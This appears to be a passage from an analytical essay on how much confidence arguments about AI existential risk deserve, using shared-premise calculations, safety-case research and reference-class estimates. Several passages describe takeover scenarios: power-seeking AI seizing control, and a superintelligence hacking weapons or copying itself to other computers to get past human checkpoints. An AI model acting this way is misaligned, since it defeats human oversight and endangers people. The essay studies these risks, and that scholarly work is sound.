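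### Five arguments and a shared premise

Suppose five arguments support the same conclusion, and each is 60% likely to be flawed. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all five are flawed is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

There is therefore a 92% chance that at least one argument is sound, even though most such arguments are flawed.

Now suppose that all five rely on the same premise, which is 40% likely to be false. If the premise is true, each argument still has a one-in-three chance of failing for some other reason. Each argument is still 60% likely to be flawed (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3), but the chance that all five are flawed is much higher:

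0.4 + 0.6 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.40

| Number of arguments | Chance all are flawed, if independent | Chance all are flawed, with the shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 22% | 42% |
| 5 | 8% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 40% |

With the shared premise, extra arguments soon stop helping, and no number of them can bring the chance that all are flawed below 40%. Checking the premise would help much more. If somebody proved it true, the chance that all five arguments are flawed would fall to 0.4%.

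A shared premise also means that a flaw in one argument can be evidence against the others. If the reader learns only that one of the five is flawed, the chance that the shared premise is false rises from 40% to 67%, and the chance that any other argument is flawed rises from 60% to 78%. But if a critic traces the flaw to a step that only that argument uses, the other four are no more likely to be flawed than before.

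### Evidence from safety engineering

Engineers sometimes use two separate arguments to show that a nuclear plant or a piece of software is safe. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculate how much confidence the second argument adds. In their example, an argument provides 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, but the assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, which reduces the confidence to 81%. The table shows the effect of adding a second argument of the same quality.

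| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two arguments |
|---|---|
| 1% (the same as if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence between the arguments, because a false assumption in one suggests that the engineers don't understand the system well. They also cite a study of physical constants such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked each other's measurements for more than a century but still overestimated their accuracy.

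Overlap between arguments matters most when they are weak. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider two lines of support that each provide 49% confidence. Together they provide 74% if they are independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap. For two arguments that provide 95% and 90%, the range is only 95% to 100%. Overlap can also be hard to see. Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree, and Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, note that a tree doesn't show how a single factor can undermine several branches.

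Adding a second argument for a claim can raise confidence in it or reduce it. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives examples of both. In one fairly plausible example, a second argument cuts the doubt about a piece of software to a third. In another, about 10,000 tests without a failure provide 99.96% confidence, but this falls to 96.7% when a mathematical check of the program also succeeds. This happens because so many perfect results are partly a sign that whatever judges the tests is broken, which casts doubt on the specification that the mathematical check relies on. Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts would ever hold the beliefs that produce this drop.

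A long list of arguments about AI could also reduce confidence, because weak arguments are easy to make up, as Ngo remarks in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*.

Hudson is more sceptical about agreement in general. *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson, 2026) imagines three people in the sixteenth century who wrongly believe, for different reasons, that the sun goes around the Earth. One trusts the Church, another finds Copernicus unconvincing, and the third has read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Hudson concludes that agreement has no special value and that what matters is how reliable each method is. This goes too far, because agreement between fairly reliable methods that fail for different reasons is evidence for their conclusion. But the three people in the example all lived on a planet that doesn't seem to move, which is much like sharing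 a premise.

### How independent the arguments for AI risk are

The number of arguments for AI risk varies with who lists them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares earlier overviews of how AI could cause a catastrophe. One lists misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance. Another lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and a third has two categories. A reader therefore can't multiply one argument's error rate by itself for each item on a list. The table shows four common arguments.

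| Argument | How a catastrophe could happen | What the argument particularly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | AI systems with unintended goals take control | Systems that want power enough to disempower humanity |
| Gradual loss of control | People hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back | Institutions that become dependent on AI |
| Misuse | People use AI to make weapons or to impose a permanent dictatorship | Somebody willing to do this |
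| Competition | Developers release unsafe systems because their rivals will | Rivals who can't agree to slow down |

These arguments are partly independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that misuse may begin with a system that works as intended, so Thorstad's objections to the idea that AI will seek power don't weaken the misuse argument. Gradual loss of control doesn't require a single powerful AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which several smaller harms compound over time.

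But all four arguments assume that AI will become capable and widely used, that people won't intervene in time, and that the damage will be permanent. Progress up to late 2026 has made the assumption about capability much more likely to be true, which strengthens all four arguments. The assumption about permanence is harder to test. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, and some might adapt even after an extreme disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain how the disaster would begin and why people would not survive and recover. A reader who doubts the second part should have less confidence in every argument that predicts extinction.

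Competition is also less separate from the other arguments than it looks, because it mainly explains why people wouldn't intervene in time. Ngo describes Paul Christiano's argument that companies or countries that slow down to make their AI safer will lose to those that don't. If rivals turned out to cooperate well, the arguments about power-seeking and gradual loss of control would weaken too.

The real arguments are probably somewhere between the two columns of the five-argument table. Nobody has measured how much their flaws overlap.

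### Several scenarios do not add up to one

The arguments in the five-argument example all support one conclusion, but arguments for AI risk often support different scenarios. Suppose a reader gives power-seeking, gradual loss of control and misuse a 3% chance each of causing a catastrophe. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9%, but each scenario is still only 3% likely, so it would be a mistake to cite the 9% as the chance that AI systems will seize power. The difference also matters for choosing safeguards, since one that stops criminals from making weapons may do nothing about gradual loss of control.

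The scenarios can also have different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, which people might survive in material comfort. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't establish any of the three. So two people who both accept "some serious risk from AI" may have different outcomes in mind without realising it.

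Shared premises have a large effect on the chance that at least one argument is sound, but little effect on the total risk when each argument concerns a different scenario. Suppose each of three arguments is 60% likely to be flawed, and its scenario carries a 5% risk if the argument is sound and no risk otherwise. The total risk is about 5.9% if the flaws are independent and 5.8% with the shared premise from the earlier example. The shared premise makes it more likely that all three arguments fail, but also more likely that all three are sound, and the two effects almost cancel out.

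### Three popular reassuring arguments

In *Arguing about Gods*, the philosopher Graham Oppy warns against adding up arguments on only one side. He discusses people who combine several arguments for or against the existence of God. If all the arguments are defective, he argues, so is the combination, and if one of them is good, the others are unnecessary. This is less helpful to a reader who can't tell which ones are good. Oppy accepts that evidence can accumulate, but thinks the only interesting question is then how probable the conclusion is given all the relevant evidence. For AI, that evidence includes the arguments that the risk is low or deserves little attention.

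In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate three arguments from the media as numbered premises and look for weaknesses. They use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of human extinction.

According to the **distraction argument**, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI already does, such as bias and misinformation, by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning the attention of companies and politicians to the future. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, but find little evidence for these effects. For instance, the governor of California signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Even a sound version of the argument would concern where people should direct their attention, not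 how likely extinction is.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. Society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, the argument goes, so it need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that separate teams could each act reasonably and still create a danger together. A defender could call this a collective failing, but then every accident with technology counts as human frailty, and the premise becomes trivial. People may also need to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

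According to the **checkpoints argument**, a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could stop it. They would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to dangerous weapons, and fail to turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could hack into weapons systems or copy itself to other computers. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but to stop there, people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

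The reply to the checkpoints argument is also conceptual, and it has a weakness. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, then infer that it would probably get around each obstacle. That inference gives little guidance about an AI that is brilliant at programming but still needs people to run its power stations, and such a system might well be built before a superintelligence.

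The arguments from frailty and checkpoints also both assume that people can become careful enough to prevent a disaster. If this is false, both fail, so reassuring arguments can be just as dependent on each other as alarming ones.

This analysis does not show that reassuring arguments have a 100% error rate. Swoboda and colleagues chose popular arguments and wrote the versions they criticised. They left out more careful work such as Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorem. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause.

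### Applying the same standard to both sides

If conceptual arguments often fail, so do reassuring ones. The RHIC safety report had a serious gap, and Yudkowsky gave up his early case for building superintelligence quickly. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, dismissed the idea that AI could wipe people out, asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" Swoboda and colleagues report that by 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, although mainly because of malicious use.

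The failure of a reassuring argument doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose a reader's other evidence implies a 10% risk, and the checkpoints argument would lower this to 2% if it were sound. A reader who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound should estimate the risk at 6%. If a critic then refutes the argument, the estimate goes back to 10%. It should rise above 10% only if the reader would expect somebody to have found a better reassuring argument if AI were safe.

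A reader who applies a high error rate to only one side can reach almost any conclusion. Suppose there is one alarming and one reassuring argument. The risk is 20% if only the alarming one is sound, 1% if only the reassuring one is sound, 4% if both are, and 5% if neither is. Both can be sound because each only makes its conclusion more probable, unlike arguments for directly contradictory claims. The table assumes the two arguments' flaws are independent.

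| Error rate for the alarming argument | Error rate for the reassuring argument | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 14.3% |

Raising the error rate from 50% to 80% on both sides changes the estimate by less than one percentage point, but using different error rates for the two sides can change it by a factor of five. When both error rates are high, the estimate depends mostly on the 5% risk that remains if neither argument is sound, and neither argument supports that number.

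## Three answers: higher, no higher, or not comparable

A reader who treats alarming and reassuring arguments alike still has to decide what error rate to give them. Some writers think arguments about advanced AI are wrong more often than published science. Others think the arguments are reliable enough for the modest purpose of raising an alarm. A few doubt that anything in the past resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough to provide an error rate.

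### The case for a higher rate

An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge may find out when it sags. Scientists get slower feedback, when other researchers build on a result and their own work fails. Someone who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity may get no decisive feedback until it is too late to use it.

Practical testing could make a large difference to error rates even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose 30 of every 100 new arguments in a field are flawed, and each round of testing exposes a third of the flawed ones that remain. After five rounds, about four flawed arguments are left alongside the 70 sound ones, an error rate of about 5%. Without testing, the rate would still be 30%.

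The subject is also remote from anything people have observed. *But AI is Different*, an unsigned essay from 2026, claims that the case for AI risk depends mainly on the premise in its title. It gives three examples of how people use this premise:

- Rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so perhaps people can control AI. The usual reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power.
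- Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so perhaps AI won't either. The reply is that a more intelligent system would find something to optimise, and ways to do it that nobody can foresee.
- A shortage of chips limits how fast AI can improve itself. The reply is that a more capable system would find a way around the shortage.

In each case a sceptic offers evidence from the past, and a defender answers that future AI will be too different for that evidence to count. The essay objects that this answer is based on a concept of intelligence rather than on observation. It also calls the premise "self-sealing", because defenders describe the future system so loosely that it can differ in whatever way their argument needs. According to the essay, this explains why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

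The essay then says that arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record, and it gives one example, a quotation from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about the factions that opposed the Russian tsars. Patel says they argued intensely about questions such as whether Russia was unique, and none of them anticipated what he considers far more important for economic development, such as entrepreneurial innovation. This is a good warning, but a single example can't provide an error rate.

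The essay also cites the fact that historians and economists still disagree about the causes of past events, such as the end of slavery, even with full archives. It infers that predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be even harder. But explaining the past isn't always easier than predicting the future. A doctor can confidently predict that heavy smokers will get more lung cancer than other people without knowing whether smoking caused a particular patient's tumour.

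The charge that no evidence can affect the premise is also too strong, since years of stagnation would have favoured the sceptics. The essay says current systems show no self-improvement, but by November 2026 METR had estimated that AI accounted for most of a large speed-up in Anthropic's progress. That estimate favours the defenders and is the kind of evidence the essay says can't exist, though it doesn't show that AI can get around a shortage of chips.

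One commenter, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent called Luci and admits a stake in the question, points out that the essay's reasoning applies to sceptics too. If people are bad at predicting unprecedented systems, they shouldn't be confident that AI will resemble past technologies either. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious, because the possible losses are so large. This is a fair reply to a sceptic who thinks the risk is negligible, but Luci still accepts that the error rate is high.

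Another commenter defended conceptual arguments as unavoidable. In their view, the fact that television and electricity didn't automate all mental work is weak evidence about AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so. They see no good alternative to conceptual thinking for questions like how likely people are to lose control of AI. That may be true, but the best available method can still be wrong most of the time.

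### Implausible claims and the evidence for them

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, gives a different reason for distrust. He thinks several claims about humanity's long-term future are implausible to begin with, and that nobody has offered enough evidence for them. One is that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about.

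Starting plausibility matters because equally strong arguments can leave their conclusions with very different probabilities. If an argument multiplies the odds of its conclusion by ten, a conclusion that started at 10% ends at about 53%, and one that started at 0.1% ends at about 1%. Someone who believed such conclusions would be wrong about half the time in the first case and about 99% of the time in the second.

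Thorstad mainly criticizes a reply he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. When a critic says a claim lacks evidence, its defender answers that the claim surely deserves at least a small probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough because so much is at stake. Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. In its most ambitious versions, the risk per century drops by a factor of 10,000 or more and stays there for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad sees no reason to give such a claim a starting probability of 1%.

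He compares it to a "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent any number of dramatic futures, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they can't all come true.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example of the gambit, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to argue that the time of perils hypothesis deserves that probability. He objected that Thorstad had earlier called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as if that were enough to dismiss it. An inconclusive case can still leave a probability high enough to matter. He also finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils.

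Chappell is right that a critic who wants to dismiss a risk has to show that it is negligible, not just that the evidence is inconclusive. But somebody still has to defend the 1%, as Thorstad says, and Chappell says he wasn't trying to. Thorstad's complaint also applies much better to a number that somebody simply asserts than to Carlsmith's 5%, which comes with a long report.

Before hearing any arguments, readers will still disagree about how plausible AI takeover is. It seems very unlikely if they start from the fact that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, but much more plausible if they start from the fact that many other large animals died out after people arrived.

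### The case that it is no higher

An argument about risk can still support its conclusion despite errors that would discredit a scientific finding, if that conclusion is modest enough. In the SCORE project's repeats of social science studies, the median effect shrank by 60%, and a drop that large can count as a failed replication by the strictest criterion. Cutting Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate by the same proportion would leave 2%. If one of his premises deserved only a tenth of the probability he gave it, the estimate would still be about 0.5%. Either error would undermine the claim that the risk is about 5%, but not the claim that it is at least 0.1%.

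The same set of arguments can therefore have very different error rates. Suppose 100 arguments each lead to an estimate of 5% for some risk. Careful checking shows that 40 of the estimates are about right. The correct figure is 1% for another 30, 0.2% for 20, and 0.001% for the remaining 10. Then 60% of the arguments are badly wrong as estimates, but only 10% fail as arguments that the risk is at least 0.1%.

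The philosopher Huw Price explains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why the modest conclusion may be enough. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could damage the rubber seals on its boosters, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

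Price thinks the journal *Nature* ignored this rule in a 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks the two sides shouldn't have to meet the same standard of proof, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from technology that threatens the whole species.

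Hardly any reassuring argument could meet that standard. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the argument's error rate would have to be below 1 in 100,000. The comparison is also incomplete, because Price doesn't say whether one flight corresponds to one AI system, one year or the whole future of the technology.

Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that doubt about a premise also lowers the estimated risk without eliminating it. A reader who sees a 30% chance that a superintelligent AI would find and follow objective moral truths, and otherwise puts the risk at 10%, would still estimate the overall risk at 7%.

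That calculation assumes that a moral AI would be safe, and Häggström points out that it might not be. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral AI might then turn all available matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. So even a fatal flaw in the standard argument wouldn't reduce the risk to zero.

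Häggström also worries that readers will take "nonzero" to mean "tiny". He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%, and says he isn't arguing that people should act on minute probabilities.

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology that humanity might not survive, the risk is credible enough to justify urgent research and precautions.

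### Whether a low bar protects any alarming claim

One objection is that almost any claim could meet a standard this low. Someone who claims that a new telescope might anger hostile aliens can also say that the claim deserves a small probability and the stakes are enormous. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. The traditional reply to Pascal is that another god might punish believers, and Thorstad thinks the only way to choose between such stories is to argue about how likely each one is.

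Price answers that he would rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Relying on expertise would rule out the telescope, since few astronomers worry about it. It is less decisive for AI, because Price acknowledges major figures on both sides. His second answer is partly circular. The people who give large probabilities mostly do so because they accept the arguments, so someone who doubts the arguments has a reason to doubt the probabilities.

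Each additional claim that relies on the low bar also weakens the overall argument. Thorstad notes that defenders use it for several disputed claims at once, including claims about ethics and decision theory. If three independent claims must all be true and each is given a 1% probability, their combined probability is one in a million.

A low bar also doesn't make errors rarer. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. The emergency room is right to act on weak signs, but most of its alarms may still be false. Price's rule is therefore a reason to tolerate a high error rate in AI risk arguments, and it is compatible with the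 view that they are wrong more often than science is.

The arguments can have a low error rate only if people draw just the modest conclusion from them. An author who defends the claim that the risk is at least 0.1%, and then recommends policies that make sense only if it is 20%, is relying on the less reliable conclusion. False alarms can also do harm. If a ban on advanced AI delayed a cure for cancer by ten years, millions of people could die, so justifying a ban requires a better estimate of the risk than justifying a research grant does.

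### The case against any comparison

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: past frequencies, a reliable theory, and a skilled forecaster's judgment.

Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can use this to estimate how often much larger impacts should happen, and use physics to work out how large one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Researchers have no comparable way to get from small AI accidents to extinction, because the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions. That leaves personal judgment, which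 Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that nobody can check a forecaster's skill on events this rare.

They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some forecasting contests use a scoring rule with an infinite penalty for assigning a 0% chance to something that happens, which rewards uncertain forecasters for choosing the higher end of a range.

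Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because they think a government shouldn't do that on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For instance, a government that banned the open release of AI models would have to justify the ban to people who wanted to use them, and couldn't do so with a number that nobody can explain. They want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. They don't object to the forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them.

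This is a strong argument about a class of events, but an error rate is calculated from a class of arguments. For example, an insurer may not know how often a new type of factory burns down but still know how often its own surveyors make mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the question of arguments when they say that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. That is true, but an outside reader could estimate this probability by studying how often similar models failed. They also concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since there is never one clearly correct class. Arguments also lack one clearly correct class, and the problem is less severe for them only because there are many more past arguments than past extinctions.

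Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still matters for the final risk estimate, even if the error rate is accurate. Someone who knew that 40% of AI risk arguments fail would also need P(X|¬A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is one of those 40%. That is the probability of an unprecedented event, the kind of number they distrust.

### Uncertainty is not evidence of safety

Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticises the mistake of acting as if there were no risk because the risk can't be estimated. He summarises this reasoning as saying that nobody has any idea what will happen and "therefore, it'll be fine". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that society should go ahead with AI.

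Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but that is no reason to relax. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts or a home on Venus, and conclude that the chance of them killing everyone is only 1%. The items aren't equally likely, and adding another hundred would halve the figure.

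He then shows that base rates can easily support either side. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, which would put the risk at about 0%. But by his account, there have been about a dozen cases in which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which would put the risk at about 100%. Anyone who cites either number still has to explain why it is the right one.

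This is a good answer to Cowen, but it only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They don't say that everything will be fine, and they want policies that are compatible with a range of risks. However, they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and suggested that policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave the defence of their claim about restrictions to a later essay.

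Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts. Another of their essays describes what they see as the median outcome, in which AI changes society and the economy slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises that essay, arguing that some of its claims about forecasting and persuasion have already turned out false or soon will. It is consistent for Narayanan and Kapoor to forecast economic change while refusing to forecast extinction, because economic change has many more precedents. But if AI progresses much faster than past technologies did, those precedents may mislead them too.

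Alexander's own solution isn't entirely satisfactory. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% probability. But then someone who knew nothing about bloxors would also have to give 50% each to their being red, blue and green, which adds up to more than 100%. His 33% estimate for extinction from AI doesn't depend on this rule, since he says it comes from thinking about the question a lot.

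### How much the choice of class matters

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the most thorough attempt to use reference classes for this question. It collects several classes that superhuman AI might belong to and works out how often members of each class cause an extinction or something comparable. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The table shows the main classes, with averages that give less weight to the cases Freitas-Groff found less convincing.

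| Reference class | Measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species of superior intelligence | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
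| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The average for new species is about 1,200 times the average for other alleged threats. Even within a class, the average depends on how it is calculated. Freitas-Groff also gives a geometric average, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root instead of adding and dividing. For new species, the ordinary average is 6.7% and the geometric average is 0.5%.

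The class of threatening inventions shows how a similar problem arises from counting. No invention has caused human extinction, but a simple frequency of zero would imply that none ever could. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical correction, which acts as if there had been one extra invention that caused half an extinction. After *n* inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

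0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting 81 separate inventions gives an estimate of 0.6%, the bottom of the range, while counting seven broad categories of invention gives about 6%, close to the top. Grouping the same inventions differently can therefore change the estimate tenfold.

People sometimes dismiss this kind of exercise as "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing its favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is still informative. The spread also shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks AI is like a new intelligent species should be much more worried than someone who thinks it is like an asteroid. Most of the classes don't support a risk above 50%, but Freitas-Groff concludes that they do support concern without relying on tiny probabilities.

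Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and non-academic, and says that readers should adjust the results using other considerations. Even so, the lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, is a thousand times Price's limit from aviation. The choice of class therefore matters little when deciding whether to take the risk seriously, but a great deal when deciding how much to give up to reduce it.

These are classes of events too, although one looks like a class of arguments. Freitas-Groff includes asteroids and similar threats because people have argued that each could cause extinction. But the low average doesn't mean those arguments were flawed, because an astronomer can have a sound argument that an asteroid has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity.

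Changing the reference class can also greatly change one person's estimate. In 2025 a writer who had worked through eleven claims about AI got a 37.5% chance of doom, then cut this to 3.38%, partly because people have so often wrongly predicted the end of the world. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) explains why the same writer now considers that cut a mistake. The writer argues that most of the failed prophets were cranks or religious zealots, so the right class is leading experts who warn that work in their own field could cause extinction. Besides AI, the writer finds only one case in that class, nuclear weapons.

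Expertise is a reasonable basis for a class because opponents can check it too. But one past case can't provide a useful error rate, especially since the danger from nuclear weapons isn't over. The writer now uses a different correction, which gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked them, along with AI experts and the public, about the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity. Their median answer for 2050 was 0.88%, and the writer's own figure had risen to 42.2%, so the combined estimate is

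0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% ≈ 17.4%

The writer's own figure rose by less than five percentage points during a year when AI improved a great deal. Most of the increase from 3.38% to 17.42% came from changing the discount. The writer admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary.

### Transferring only part of the rate

A reader can accept the rates from science for some kinds of error but not others. An argument is sound only if it has no serious slip in calculation or derivation, no faulty inference, and no false premise that matters. The evidence on each of these conditions might come from a different source. In the table's two sets of illustrative numbers, each probability assumes that the argument has met the conditions above it.

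| Test | Possible source of evidence | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious slip | Published science | 98% | 98% |
| No faulty inference | Philosophy | 70% | 90% |
| No false premise that matters | Past forecasts | 60% | 90% |
| Passes all three | | 41% | 79% |
| **Error rate** | | **59%** | **21%** |

The pessimistic result comes from multiplying the three chances of passing and subtracting the product from one:

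1 − (0.98 × 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.59

Only the figure for slips is based on much data. In the audit of mathematics preprints, about 6% of all papers and 1.5% of the most recent ones had major errors, so 98% is near the optimistic end of that range. Using 94% instead would raise the error rates only slightly, from 59% to 61% and from 21% to 24%.

No data directly support the figure for faulty inference. Surveys of philosophers count people with false beliefs, and computers have checked only arguments that somebody found interesting. Thorstad finds a gap between wanting power and wanting enough of it to disempower humanity. This is an example of a faulty inference, but one example doesn't show how common such gaps are. The figure for faulty inference matters much more than the one for slips. Raising it from 70% to 90% in the pessimistic column would lower the error rate from 59% to 47%.

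Past forecasts provide some data on how often premises turn out false, but not for the premises that matter most. The questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covered only the next few years, and the forecasters gave probabilities, so the results can't easily be converted into a share of premises that turned out false. They are even weaker evidence about a premise like Carlsmith's fifth, that a disaster would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power.

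Multiplying the figures can also give the wrong answer if they come from separate studies. A vague word can lead to both a faulty inference and a false premise, so the same argument may fail more than one test. If 2% of all arguments contain a slip, 30% a faulty inference and 40% a false premise, the error rate ranges from 40% with as much overlap as possible to 72% with none. For the optimistic figures, the range is 10% to 22%.

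The last test doesn't belong in a correction to Carlsmith's estimate, because his six probabilities already allow for false premises. Without that test, the error rate is 31% with the pessimistic figures and 12% with the optimistic ones. The table shows how these rates would change a stated risk of 5%.

| Error rate | If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed | If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed |
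|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 31% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
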